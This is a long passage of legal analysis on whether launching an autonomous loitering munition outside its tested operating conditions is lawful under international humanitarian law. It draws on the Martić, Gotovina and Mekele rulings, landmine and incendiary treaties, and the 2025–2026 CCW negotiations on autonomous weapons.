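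The ICRC accepts that an attacker may weigh several strikes together when they serve one limited operation, such as knocking out the radars of a single air-defence system. If the strikes are unconnected, the attacker must weigh the advantage of each one separately. A captain who sends ten munitions after ten scattered groups of tanks therefore cannot justify a disproportionate strike by citing the advantage of the other nine, even if every munition was inside its envelope.

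### Four launches

**Dusk over empty desert.** Suppose the captain launches at dusk over a stretch of desert with no road, where drones have watched all day and seen no civilians. The light is outside the envelope, and nobody knows the munition's error rate at dusk. On Schmitt and Thurnher's reasoning, this does not make the attack unlawful, because there is no civilian vehicle for the munition to mistake for a tank. The captain must still keep the munition in the area, and the map boundary and 30-minute timer do this.

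The law also protects the enemy's military ambulances, and some have the same tracks and hull as fighting vehicles. If the captain knows that a field hospital is nearby, the missing evidence about how the weapon performs at dusk matters again. Otherwise the launch is probably lawful under the rules on attack, though it may still breach orders.

At midday, over open country, there are only 30 civilian vehicles in the area. The captain can see on a scout drone's pictures that they are refugees on tractors and trailers, and that the enemy tanks are on the same road. The launch meets every approved condition. But the 1% error rate counts only civilian vehicles that the munition attacks by mistake, not people the explosion kills when the munition correctly hits a tank next to them, and a crowded trailer holds many more people than a car.

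Discussing how such weapons might be programmed, Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that accepting one civilian death for each enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. A strike that would probably kill ten people in a trailer is far beyond that, although the figure is only an illustration and tanks about to shell a town would justify more harm. If the refugees will turn off the road in 20 minutes and the tanks will not get away, waiting is a feasible precaution that the captain must take. Launching at once would then be unlawful under Article 57, and perhaps also disproportionate.

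Suppose the manual also forbids launches in winds above 40 kilometres an hour, because a gust could throw the munition back at the soldiers launching it. The captain launches at 50, and the munition gets safely into the air. In trials, engineers launched it from a sheltered site, and it flew well in much stronger winds. The captain has broken a safety rule and risked the crew's lives, but has not made the attack more dangerous to civilians. The law on attacks protects civilians and enemy soldiers, not the attacker's own crew, so Article 51(4) does not cover this launch.

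The answer would change if the engineers had set the same limit because strong winds pushed the munition off course near its target. The two limits could look identical in a manual. A captain who does not know the reason should assume the limit protects civilians, since wrongly assuming otherwise could kill them.

**Heavier traffic, with worse alternatives.** In daylight, ten tanks are about to escape along a road with 70 civilian vehicles around them, over the limit of 40. The only other weapons within range are howitzers, and shelling the road would probably hit several cars. The relevant precaution is Article 57(2)(a)(ii), on the choice of weapons and methods, which Schmitt and Thurnher treat as the most important rule for autonomous weapons. It forbids using one if a weapon under human control would do less harm to civilians, unless that weapon would lower the chance of success or put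 its operator at significant risk. They point out that the rule can also favour the autonomous weapon when it is expected to do less harm.

If the munition still attacks 1% of civilian vehicles in the heavier traffic, the chance that it hits one of the 70 before it finds a tank is about 6%. Denser traffic might raise the error rate, but even if the rate were four times as high, the chance would be about one in five, and one warhead can hit only one vehicle. The captain has no test results for 70 vehicles but can roughly estimate how bad the outcome might be and compare it with the harm expected from the shells. On these figures the munition is the better choice, and firing the howitzers instead would be hard to defend.

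But Article 57(2)(a)(ii) governs only the captain's choice between ways of attacking. It does not permit an attack that Article 51 forbids, and the captain can always decide not to attack. If the expected harm is excessive even with the munition, the lawful course is to let the tanks go. If the harm is not excessive, the launch is probably lawful even though it exceeds the traffic limit.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

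Schmitt and Thurnher wrote in response to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They thought supporters of a ban underestimated how far existing law would already control such weapons. A commander must understand the weapon's limitations and judge whether it will perform lawfully in the particular place, and lawyers can then ask whether that judgment was reasonable. Their questions would include how accurately the weapon could assess the conditions it met and how quickly those conditions were changing. Schmitt and Thurnher also argued that a launch generally becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon operates after it was last programmed. Under this approach, the envelope is strong evidence of what a reasonable commander would have done.

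The weakness of their approach is that it gives a captain little guidance in advance, because the word "reasonable" does not settle whether 70 vehicles is too many. Bruun and colleagues found that states and experts agree that users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, but do not agree on the conditions in which users no longer can. The experts doubted that anyone could list such conditions in the abstract, because the weapon, the user and the surroundings all affect one another. Bruun and colleagues advised states to work through concrete scenarios instead.

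Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) provide scenarios on land, at sea and in the air in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, but deliberately give no legal conclusions. They report that many disagreements about autonomous weapons come from much older disputes over how to read the law of war, and that these weapons make those disputes worse. If that is right, better test data would tell commanders more about their weapons but would not settle how much doubt the law allows.

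The ICRC agrees with Schmitt and Thurnher that existing law is strict, but it also wants a treaty because states draw different limits from the same rules. The ICRC's position seems stronger on use outside the envelope. A reckless launch can be unlawful under the existing rules, but two armies could apply those rules in good faith to the same 70 vehicles and reach opposite results.

The captain's launch at dusk over 70 vehicles is not one of those close cases, unless the brigade has good evidence about dusk. The heavy traffic alone might be acceptable, because the captain could estimate the effect of more vehicles, but nobody can make the same estimate for dusk. Even a record of no errors over 30 vehicles at dusk would not rule out an error rate close to 10%. At that rate, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle would be about 40%, even with ten tanks on the road and a munition that recognised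 them as well as it does by day. The ICRC would call the launch indiscriminate. Schmitt and Thurnher would ask whether a reasonable commander would have made it, and the escaping tanks would count in the captain's favour, but probably not enough to make the launch reasonable.

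## Court rulings on weapons used beyond their known performance

Judges have ruled on attacks with weapons that performed poorly or were unproven in the conditions where they were used. Three of these cases arose from wars in the 1990s, and none of the three involved an autonomous weapon. The attackers used unguided rockets, artillery, and cluster bombs that pilots dropped with the help of aiming computers. Each dispute was partly about what the weapon could hit.

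### Rockets at the edge of their range

On 1 May 1995 the Croatian army attacked Western Slavonia, part of a self-declared Serb republic inside Croatia. The republic's president, Milan Martić, responded by ordering rocket attacks on Zagreb, the Croatian capital. His forces moved an M-87 Orkan rocket launcher to about 50 kilometres south of the city and fired on 2 and 3 May.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court, later tried Milan Martić. Its trial judgment, *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2007), records that on the first day the rockets struck streets in the city centre, a school and a village near the airport, killing five people and injuring at least 160. On the second day they struck the national theatre and a children's hospital, injuring 54 people and killing two, one of them a police officer who was trying to defuse a bomblet outside the hospital.

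The Orkan has no guidance system and is used mainly against soldiers and armoured vehicles. The version that hit Zagreb opens 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground and scatters 288 bomblets over about two hectares. Each bomblet releases 420 pellets that can kill within ten metres.

The distance between the rocket's aiming point and the point where it opens varies with range. An artillery expert calculated this error from the rocket's firing tables, which give the expected spread at different distances. At 49 kilometres, the rocket may open anywhere in an ellipse that extends 972 metres from its centre along one axis and 1,032 metres along the other. The judges accepted a figure of about 1,000 metres in any direction at the maximum range of 50 kilometres. They found that the crews had fired from 47 to 51 kilometres away.

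The defence pointed out that Zagreb contained military targets, including the Defence Ministry, the presidential palace and the airport. The judges called this irrelevant, because at that range the rocket was "incapable of hitting specific targets". They concluded from the range and the spread that the weapon was indiscriminate. They inferred from this, and from Martić's knowledge of the rocket's effects, that he had deliberately directed the attack at the people of Zagreb.

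The Defence Ministry's compound measured about 300 by 400 metres, or 12 hectares, while the rockets' dispersion ellipse covers about 315 hectares. If rockets opened evenly across the ellipse, only one in 26 would open above the ministry. Rockets tend to bunch towards the aiming point, which improves the odds, but most would still open over the surrounding city.

Martić appealed, arguing that the Orkan was precise even at maximum range. He cited a memorandum by UN military observers that gave the rocket's typical spread as an ellipse of 180 by 165 metres. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2008), the appeals judges rejected this figure because the memorandum did not explain how it was calculated, and the spread depends on the range. They added that even a spread of that size would hardly make the trial finding unreasonable.

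This last point is weaker because an ellipse 180 metres long and 165 metres wide would fit inside the ministry's compound, although some bomblets from a rocket that opened near its edge could still have landed in the streets outside. With the smaller figure, the defence would have had a real argument about at least one target. The finding is convincing because the court had data for almost exactly the distance from which the crews fired.

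The trial judges called the Orkan "an indiscriminate weapon" in general terms, but they based this on the range and the crowded city. The appeals judges upheld the finding for the circumstances of the case, which is the sounder reading. The reasoning gives no grounds for condemning the same rocket if a crew fired it from much closer at tanks spread over empty country.

The crews had also not clearly exceeded the rocket's maximum range of 50 kilometres, since some of the possible firing positions were within it. The rocket seems to have performed much as its tables predicted, and the attack was unlawful because that performance was far too poor for a target in a city. Firing from within the maximum range was no defence, because that range is only the distance the rocket can fly.

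### The 200-metre margin

Three months after the attacks on Zagreb, the Croatian army retook most of the Serb-held territory in an offensive called Operation Storm. General Ante Gotovina ordered Knin and several other towns to be put "under artillery fire". In 2011 an ICTY trial chamber convicted him of taking part in a plan to drive Serb civilians out of the region, and treated the unlawful shelling of four towns as the main means of doing so. The trial judges found that 600 shells hit Knin on 4 August 1995 and 300 the next day, according to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal.

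The towns contained lawful targets, such as barracks and a headquarters, so the trial judges had to work out what the gunners had been aiming at. They compared where shells had landed with the positions of known military targets. They treated a shell that landed within 200 metres of a target as aimed at it, and one that landed farther away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack.

The gunners fired at Knin with 130-millimetre guns from 25 to 27 kilometres away, and with BM-21 launchers, which fire salvoes of unguided rockets, from 18 to 20 kilometres away. Three witnesses gave the court accuracy figures.

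| Witness | Weapon and distance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Konings, Dutch artillery officer and expert witness | 155-millimetre gun, 14.5 kilometres | Up to 55 metres in range from internal factors, plus 18 to 60 metres for each outside factor, such as wind or air temperature |
| Marko Rajčić, chief of artillery in Gotovina's command | 130-millimetre gun, 26 kilometres | 70 to 75 metres in distance |
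| Andrew Leslie, UN officer in Knin with artillery experience | 130-millimetre guns and BM-21 launchers, among others | A first shot within 400 metres of the target is acceptable |

In the appeal judgment, ICTY (2012), the judges found that the trial chamber had neither linked its 200-metre margin of error to any evidence nor explained how it chose the figure. No witness had given that number. Konings's figures were for a much shorter distance, and he had said that errors grow with range. The trial chamber had also used one margin for all four towns, although it found that the firing distances differed by as much as eight kilometres. It had made no findings about the wind or temperature on the day. It had rejected Leslie's figure partly because it was unclear which of these factors he had considered, but it had not accounted for them in its own.

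The prosecution replied that 200 metres was a generous margin in Gotovina's favour. This is a reasonable defence of a rough number, since a court may give the accused the benefit of a wide margin. But the trial judges had not said they chose it for this reason, and the margin was not obviously generous. Konings named four outside factors. If each pushed a shell 60 metres in the same direction, at little more than half the range from which the guns fired at Knin, the total error would be nearly 300 metres.

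According to the ICTY's oral summary of the judgment, all five appeals judges agreed that the trial chamber had derived the margin of error wrongly. They split three to two on the consequences. The majority held that without an established margin, they could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target. They also noted that gunners in Knin might have been firing at moving military vehicles. The majority found the remaining evidence too ambiguous to prove unlawful shelling and overturned the convictions.

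This second conclusion is harder to accept. By Gotovina's own count, 13 shells landed outside even Leslie's 400-metre margin, and the prosecution said some landed 700 to 800 metres from any identified target. No witness's figures explain misses that large. The majority relied on the possibility of moving targets in Knin, but accepted that there was no sign of them in the other three towns. Its reasoning still shows how demanding a criminal court can be when the prosecution's case depends on a technical figure.

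The judges also said they took no position on whether using a weapon with a particular margin of error would be lawful, and they did not replace the 200-metre figure with another.

### Cluster bombs at Mekele

The third ruling comes from the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which the two states set up after their 1998–2000 war. It decided claims between the states and did not try individuals. In a 2004 award, it considered an air raid on the Ethiopian town of Mekele.

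On 5 June 1998 Eritrea and Ethiopia each bombed one of the other's airports. Both airports housed military aircraft, and the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission had no doubt that both were lawful targets. But Eritrean aircraft also dropped cluster bombs around the Ayder School in Mekele. Ethiopia counted 53 civilians dead, including 12 schoolchildren, and 185 wounded. It claimed Eritrea had bombed the neighbourhood on purpose, while Eritrea claimed the bombs had fallen there by accident.

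The Commission held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, the standard in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which it applied as customary law because Eritrea was not a party to the Protocol. It did not find a deliberate attack on civilians, because Eritrea had good reason to use its few aircraft against the airport, but it did not accept accident as a sufficient answer. The pilots and the people who programmed the aiming computers had little experience with those computers. Two aircraft on separate flights had also bombed the same wrong area, and the Commission thought it very unlikely that two separately programmed computers had made an identical error.

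At Mekele, the Commission found fault with sending out crews and equipment without enough care to make sure that the bombs would reach the airport. It did not need to establish exactly what had gone wrong with the computers. In Martić, by contrast, the court needed to know the rocket's error at a particular range, and the case in Gotovina failed for lack of such a figure.

Standards of proof explain some of the difference. A criminal court must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt, whereas the Commission could find a state liable if it failed to rebut convincing evidence. Even so, the Commission dismissed Ethiopia's complaints of indiscriminate shelling in the district of Irob because the evidence did not show what military operations the shelling had accompanied.

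### From aiming errors to recognition errors

The reasoning in Martić applies to an autonomous weapon that performed badly when tested in the conditions of the attack. Suppose testers had flown the hypothetical munition at dusk and it had attacked 20% of the civilian vehicles it detected. The captain then launches it at dusk over 70 civilian vehicles and ten tanks. If it comes across them in random order, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle first is about 60%. A captain who had those results would be in much the same position as someone who fired an Orkan at a ministry from 49 kilometres, and a court could use the test report as the ICTY used the firing tables.

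In the original example, however, nobody has tested the munition at dusk. A rocket's spread grows fairly steadily with distance, so an expert can estimate it at untested ranges. The performance of learned recognition software doesn't change in a similarly predictable way from day to dusk, so a court could have excellent records of the munition's daytime performance and still know almost nothing about how it was likely to perform in the attack under review.

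The method in Gotovina also depends on an aiming point. The trial judges could ask how far a shell had landed from a barracks because gunners choose where to aim, and a shell that lands elsewhere has missed. If the captain's munition dives accurately into a bus three kilometres from the nearest tank, it has selected the wrong object rather than missed an aiming point, so a court could infer nothing about the captain's intent from the distance to the tank.

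A single strike on a bus would also prove little about the munition. Even inside the envelope, with 40 civilian vehicles and ten tanks in the area, about 4% of launches would hit a civilian vehicle. An inquiry should therefore expect about two such hits in 50 launches. If it found 12, it would have strong evidence that the munition was performing much worse than in the tests, but it would still have to find out why. The munition's sensor recordings, if it made and kept any, might show the cause better than craters could in Knin.

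The approved limits raise the same difficulty as the 200-metre margin. A prosecutor might argue that 70 civilian vehicles were too many because the manual allowed 40. Following Gotovina, the defence would ask where the 40 came from. If an official had set it merely out of caution, exceeding it would prove little more than disobedience. Leslie's figure has a similar weakness, because the error an artillery officer accepts in a first shot does not show how far shells usually stray. Prosecutors would need the test data behind the limit, and a state that classifies its weapons reviews may not hand that over.

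The same rule would restrict the defence. A captain could not rely on the 1% error rate at dusk, because it comes from daylight tests, just as figures for a gun at 14.5 kilometres could not establish its accuracy at 26 kilometres. In a criminal trial, though, the burden of proof is on the prosecution, so the captain would not have to prove any error rate.

Neither Yugoslav case decides whether the ICRC is right that launching a weapon without knowing how it will behave is itself unlawful, like blind firing. In Gotovina, the judges lacked evidence about what the gunners had done. The ICRC's argument concerns what the attacker knew at the time, and a court could establish from training records and the manual that a captain had no information about how the weapon performs at dusk.

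The Mekele ruling comes closer to an answer. The Commission examined the conduct of the people who programmed and used the aiming computers, and an inquiry into an autonomous weapon could do the same. It could ask whether the army had trained the captain on the munition's limits, and whether anyone had checked the software version or counted the vehicles on the road. It could find too little care without first calculating the error rate at dusk. The law requires only feasible precautions, and a captain with less than an hour before the tanks escaped could do less than an air force planning a raid. But the army could have trained its captains months earlier.

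The Commission was suspicious that two separately programmed computers had apparently made the same error, but this reasoning does not transfer easily to the captain's munition. Every copy runs the same software, so ten munitions could make the same mistake on the same evening without any carelessness by the crews that launched them. Repetition matters instead because the first error gives warning of the next. The trial judges in Martić said that extensive media coverage of the first day's attack had made the Orkan's effects known beyond doubt before the second. Similarly, a brigade that sees its munition destroy a bus on Monday can no longer call the error unforeseeable if it launches the same version in the same conditions on Tuesday.

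The Commission also held a state liable. A state answers for the combined failures of its pilots, programmers and planners, so the award does not show that any one of them broke the law. A captain the army never trained could have a good personal defence even if the launch put the state in breach.

The same award briefly addresses anti-personnel mines, which their victims set off and which the ICRC counts as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Ethiopia complained about Eritrea's mines in Irob. The Commission found that Eritrea had used many of them, but that the evidence did not show a pattern of unlawful use because they seemed to be mostly part of the defences around its trenches. It said that customary law in principle allows minefields for that purpose.

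This finding depended on where soldiers had laid the mines and what they were protecting, not on an error rate, because a mine cannot tell a soldier from a farmer at all. This fits Schmitt and Thurnher's argument that a weapon unable to recognise civilians can still be lawful where its users keep it away from them. But a mine stays where soldiers put it, and the captain's munition searches 20 square kilometres, including the road with the 70 civilian vehicles. The finding on mines would help a captain who launched over empty desert, but not one who launched over that road.

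## Limits of use written into treaties, and the proposals for autonomous weapons

The customary rule that the Claims Commission applied to Eritrea's minefields contains no measurements. Some treaties are more exact and forbid a weapon unless it has a particular feature or the commander uses it in particular conditions. These requirements apply even if no national official has written them into a manual, and none can waive them.

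### Sea mines

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Many broke loose and went on sinking merchant ships after the war ended. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 therefore begins with conditions on the design of mines and torpedoes. A navy may lay unanchored contact mines only if they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. It may lay anchored ones only if they become harmless as soon as they break free of their moorings. It may not use torpedoes that stay dangerous after they miss.

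An officer who lays drifting mines has to know how the mine works and when control of it ends, because the one-hour limit runs from that moment, not from the laying. The captain's munition has a stricter time limit, since its 30 minutes run from launch whether or not anyone is watching it.

The Convention sets no fixed lifetime for anchored mines that stay on their moorings and relies instead on the navy's conduct. The navy must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and do its utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If it stops watching them, it must notify shipowners and governments of the danger zone as soon as military needs permit, a condition that leaves a good deal of room for delay.

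The Convention applies only if every state fighting in the war is a party, and states whose mines lacked the required features promised only to convert them as soon as possible. It sets no acceptable failure rate, so on a literal reading a single drifting mine that stays live after an hour is a breach, but the drafters did not specify how a navy should test its mines.

### Landmines

Amended Protocol II of 1996 sets a maximum failure rate for some anti-personnel mines. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. Most states have since given up anti-personnel mines under the 1997 Ottawa Convention. The United States and Russia have not joined that convention, but both are parties to Amended Protocol II.

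Under the Protocol, how a commander may use an anti-personnel mine depends on how reliably the mine stops working. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10% fail to destroy themselves and the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail in at most 1% of cases.

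A commander may lay mines in open ground if they meet this standard. Otherwise, the mines must go inside a marked perimeter, with a fence or something equivalent and soldiers monitoring it to keep civilians out. The unit must clear the mines before it leaves, unless another state's forces take over these duties. Units may place directional mines, which throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees, without the fence for up to 72 hours if they stay close by and keep civilians away. Anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance must always meet the standard.

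If enemy action forces the unit to give up the perimeter and makes its duties impossible to carry out, the Protocol suspends those duties until the unit regains control. Enemy forces who capture the area must maintain the protections as far as feasible. A unit that chooses to leave the minefield without clearing it or handing it over breaks the Protocol.

This treaty comes closest, of the older ones, to binding a commander to a weapon's tested performance. An officer in the field cannot measure a failure rate of one in 1,000, because showing it directly with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,000 mines without a single failure. The commander therefore has to rely on the state's tests, and must check which kind of mine the army has issued before deciding whether to build a fence.

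### Incendiary weapons

The limits in the CCW's Protocol III, from 1980, depend on where the target is, not on tests. Before using an incendiary weapon, one designed to burn, a commander must check whether the target lies within a "concentration of civilians", which includes towns and villages as well as temporary gatherings such as camps and columns of refugees. If it does, the commander may not attack it with incendiary weapons dropped from aircraft. Incendiary weapons fired from the ground are lawful only if the target is clearly separated from the civilians and the commander takes all feasible precautions to confine the fire to it.

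Whether the condition is met can change more than once in an afternoon. If refugees stop beside a fuel depot, the ban on air-dropped incendiaries covers the depot until they move on, however valuable it is. Proportionality, by contrast, would let a commander weigh the depot's value against the harm to the refugees.

Some governments think that a condition this rigid can do harm. When the United States joined Protocol III in 2009, it reserved the right to use incendiary weapons within a concentration of civilians where it judged they would cause fewer casualties or less damage than the alternatives. The captain who prefers the munition to howitzers on a road with 70 civilian vehicles reasons the same way.

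Treaties formally bind states, but these rules govern the act of laying, firing or dropping the weapon, so an officer can put the state in breach without hurting anyone. Because the treaty sets the numerical limit, a court would not have to ask where it came from, as the judges in Gotovina did. The officer's own criminal liability is narrower. Amended Protocol II requires penal sanctions for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in violation of its rules, but not for every breach, such as a missing fence.

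### The draft rules of December 2025

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. From 2024, a group of government experts worked on a draft, which the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The group's task was to agree on "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty.

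The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) forbids the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. It also recommends that states limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon may undertake by itself. They should keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and people should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should deactivate itself.

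Under the draft, states should ensure that the chain of command and operators understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects in different circumstances. The draft proposes doing this through testing, including realistic simulations, and through training with proper instructions. States should also review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets.

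Apart from the prohibition, nearly all the provisions here that would constrain the captain are recommendations to states. They use the word "should", and the list of measures is open-ended.

### What changed before September 2026

All 128 parties to the CCW agreed on a final text on the night of 4 September 2026, according to the Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Some of the December limits had been dropped before the last week of talks, and others were challenged during it.

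The restriction to military objects no longer appeared in the draft of July 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed restoring it in a narrower form, covering only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC argues that an object that is military only through its use, such as a civilian bus carrying soldiers, may have gone back to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The hypothetical munition already meets this condition, but another state could approve a munition for use against any vehicle its enemy is using.

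The limit on the number of engagements lasted longer. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement that Bonnie Docherty delivered on 1 September, still lists it among the things worth keeping. The chair then proposed deleting it. The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows Denmark welcoming the deletion and Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asking to restore the words. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered them, but argued that requiring a new authorisation after a set number of attacks was a practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intent. Delegates settled the wording of these paragraphs in informal meetings, so the transcripts don't record the result. The limit makes no difference to the captain's munition, which has a single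 warhead, but it might matter more than a timer for a weapon that can attack repeatedly.

On 3 September the chair also removed a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The paragraph concerned governments, not commanders. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal.

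A smaller change may matter more to the captain. The December draft would have required states to ensure that the weapon's capabilities and limitations "are understood". The chair amended the later version so that they could be understood, reasoning that nobody can guarantee understanding. That is fair, but an army that prints the munition's test results in a manual has made them understandable without ensuring that the captain understood them.

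Although some of the text was cut, the ICRC's paper shows that the July draft added a requirement, missing from the December version, that autonomous weapons be adequately predictable and reliable. Some delegations objected that these terms have no agreed meaning in IHL, but the chair seems to have kept them and explained what they require.

Delegates also replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel favoured the change because the older phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon throughout its operation. Pakistan feared that the new phrase could allow a machine to supply the control.

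The chair also recorded a shared understanding of which weapons the text covers. Under it, a weapon counts if it can identify, select and attack targets without intervention, whatever its designers intended. A "specific group of targets" means a group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses its own targets from within a class is still covered. The definition therefore includes the captain's munition, which searches for any tank in 20 square kilometres, but might not include a swarm launched at one formation that scouts have spotted.

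According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report was "significantly watered down" but left open the possibility of going further. The chair called the result monumental. Austria had wanted more but considered the common understandings "no minor feat".

### Whether the listed limits are compulsory

The sharpest disagreement at the last session was over whether states must apply all the measures of control or may choose among them. Each side claimed that its position was existing law.

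The ICRC held that every measure on the list is required for every autonomous weapon, although the details vary by case. In its view, the measures follow from the duty to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects and reflect what armed forces already do. It pointed out that they are undemanding, since the text sets no maximum area or duration. Bangladesh and Belgium also wanted binding language. Pakistan said that if states could not agree to make the list mandatory, they should at least not make it optional.

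Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances, because what international humanitarian law demands depends on the situation. Israel called them practical tools and wanted the words "where appropriate" added. China proposed the largest cut to the limits themselves, keeping types of targets but deleting scale, duration and area. Norway thought the chair's opening sentence could reconcile the differing positions because it made the list neither mandatory nor optional.

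The United States took a position between these two. It accepted that the rules on attack always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects (including civilian deaths), and measures that limit civilian harm. How much assessment is possible depends on the time available. It objected to "can limit" as too weak, since attackers must limit the harm, not just be able to. But it treated restrictions on duration and area as examples of such measures, alongside changing the time or place of an attack. That wording comes closer to the captain's case than the December draft does, because waiting for daylight is a change of timing.

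The American delegation also borrowed from the law on landmines. It rejected the idea that people must be able to deactivate an autonomous weapon "in a timely manner", because IHL sets no general time limits on weapons. It instead proposed language based on Article 6(3) of Amended Protocol II, which covers anti-vehicle mines scattered from a distance. Such mines must, to the extent feasible, stop working when they no longer serve the military purpose for which the attacker placed them. Delegates who wanted a firmer limit might have pointed to the Protocol's 30- and 120-day limits for anti-personnel mines, since the military-purpose standard leaves the length of the flight to the commander.

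Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript records a preparatory meeting in September at which Russia's delegate said that human control helps ensure compliance with IHL but that each state should decide its forms and methods. At the same meeting, Austria warned that many different national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law, and it wanted the agreed elements to become the basis for negotiating a protocol.

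Türkiye recorded a reservation before the text was adopted. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, its delegate stated that the elements neither create new legal obligations nor expand existing ones. Türkiye reads the word "must" in the text as referring to duties that a state already has, which matters because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It also refused to treat the wording as evidence of customary law. The delegate listed six paragraphs that contain "must". The list did not include the paragraph on measures of control, but it was not meant to be complete.

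This reservation is hard to dismiss because the group had no mandate to make law, and France and Portugal both stressed that the text was not a treaty. A prosecutor could cite the elements as a sign of what states consider careful conduct, but the defence would cite Türkiye's statement early in its reply.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, that had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The ICRC wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty in 2027.

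The conference ran a day over and ended on 21 November with less than that. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, states that the talks aim to regulate autonomous weapons by 2028, and that around 100 nations backed the move while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes a similar split, in which a majority favoured a binding agreement and countries that have the technology were reluctant.

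The mandate leaves open whether the result will be binding. A state that joined a protocol could break it by letting a munition fly with no limit on its area, while under a political declaration the same state would face criticism but no legal claim under the new text. Delegates would also have to settle September's disputes again, including whether the measures are compulsory and whether autonomous weapons may attack anything that is not military by nature. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the September draft did not contain. Since the CCW works by consensus, any one of the reluctant states can block an outcome there.

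### Whether the proposals would bind the captain to the envelope

Even if the December list were compulsory, it would not require the captain to use the munition only within its certified conditions. The table compares those conditions with the limits in that draft, which went further than later versions on several points.

| Condition in the munition's approval | Nearest limit in the December 2025 draft |
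|---|---|
| Only tanks and self-propelled guns | Limits on types of targets; military objects only |
| Open country | A defined perimeter, but no limit on the kind of terrain |
| Daytime | None |
| 30 minutes | A limit on duration, with no figure |
| At most 40 civilian vehicles in the area | None, beyond the aim of reducing harm to civilians |
| One software version | State review of modifications with a significant impact |

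The captain exceeded the conditions on light and traffic, but the draft's list includes neither. The munition was targeting tanks, it had one warhead, and its timer and map boundary were working, so the launch stayed within every limit in the draft. The listed measures restrict how far and how long a weapon may act, but they do not address whether its sensors work in the conditions of the day, which is much of what testers examine.

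Where the two overlap, the draft lets the user set the figure. A captain who reset the timer to 45 minutes would still have limited the duration, although the approval allows only 30. The ICRC noted that the measures contain no thresholds to reassure states that they could accept them, but without thresholds a commander would also learn little from the measures about a particular weapon.

The draft's general prohibition comes closer to limiting use to certified operating conditions. If nobody has tested the munition at dusk, one can argue that its effects at that hour "cannot be anticipated". The ICRC reads the clause as implementing the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, so the same argument is already available under Additional Protocol I. The argument would be stronger under a treaty that also required testing in varied conditions, because a captain could no longer treat a gap in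 the tests as a technicality. It would still depend on how much uncertainty the law allows.

A treaty could close the gap by forbidding the use of an autonomous weapon outside the conditions in which the state has tested and approved it. The captain would then know the limit, and a court would not need to estimate an error rate for dusk. Neither the December draft nor the changes that states fought over in September contained such a rule, and there are good reasons to hesitate. Each state would set its own limits. A government that approved its munition for any light and any traffic, on thin evidence, would hardly restrict its commanders, while a careful government's commanders could violate the treaty by going even slightly beyond its cautious limits. Because states may keep their approvals secret, their opponents could not tell whether a launch had broken the rule. Outside the approved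 conditions, a captain whose only alternative was howitzers would have to use them, or let the tanks go, even when the munition was likely to harm fewer people.

Amended Protocol II avoids the first of these problems by setting the failure rate in the treaty itself. That works for a mine because testers only need to find out whether it still works after a given number of days. A munition that recognises tanks has a different error rate for each combination of light, terrain and traffic, and states that fought over whether to keep "number of engagements" are unlikely to agree on a table of those rates. The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature is more practical because a commander can check it without any test data, as with the ban on dropping incendiaries near civilians.

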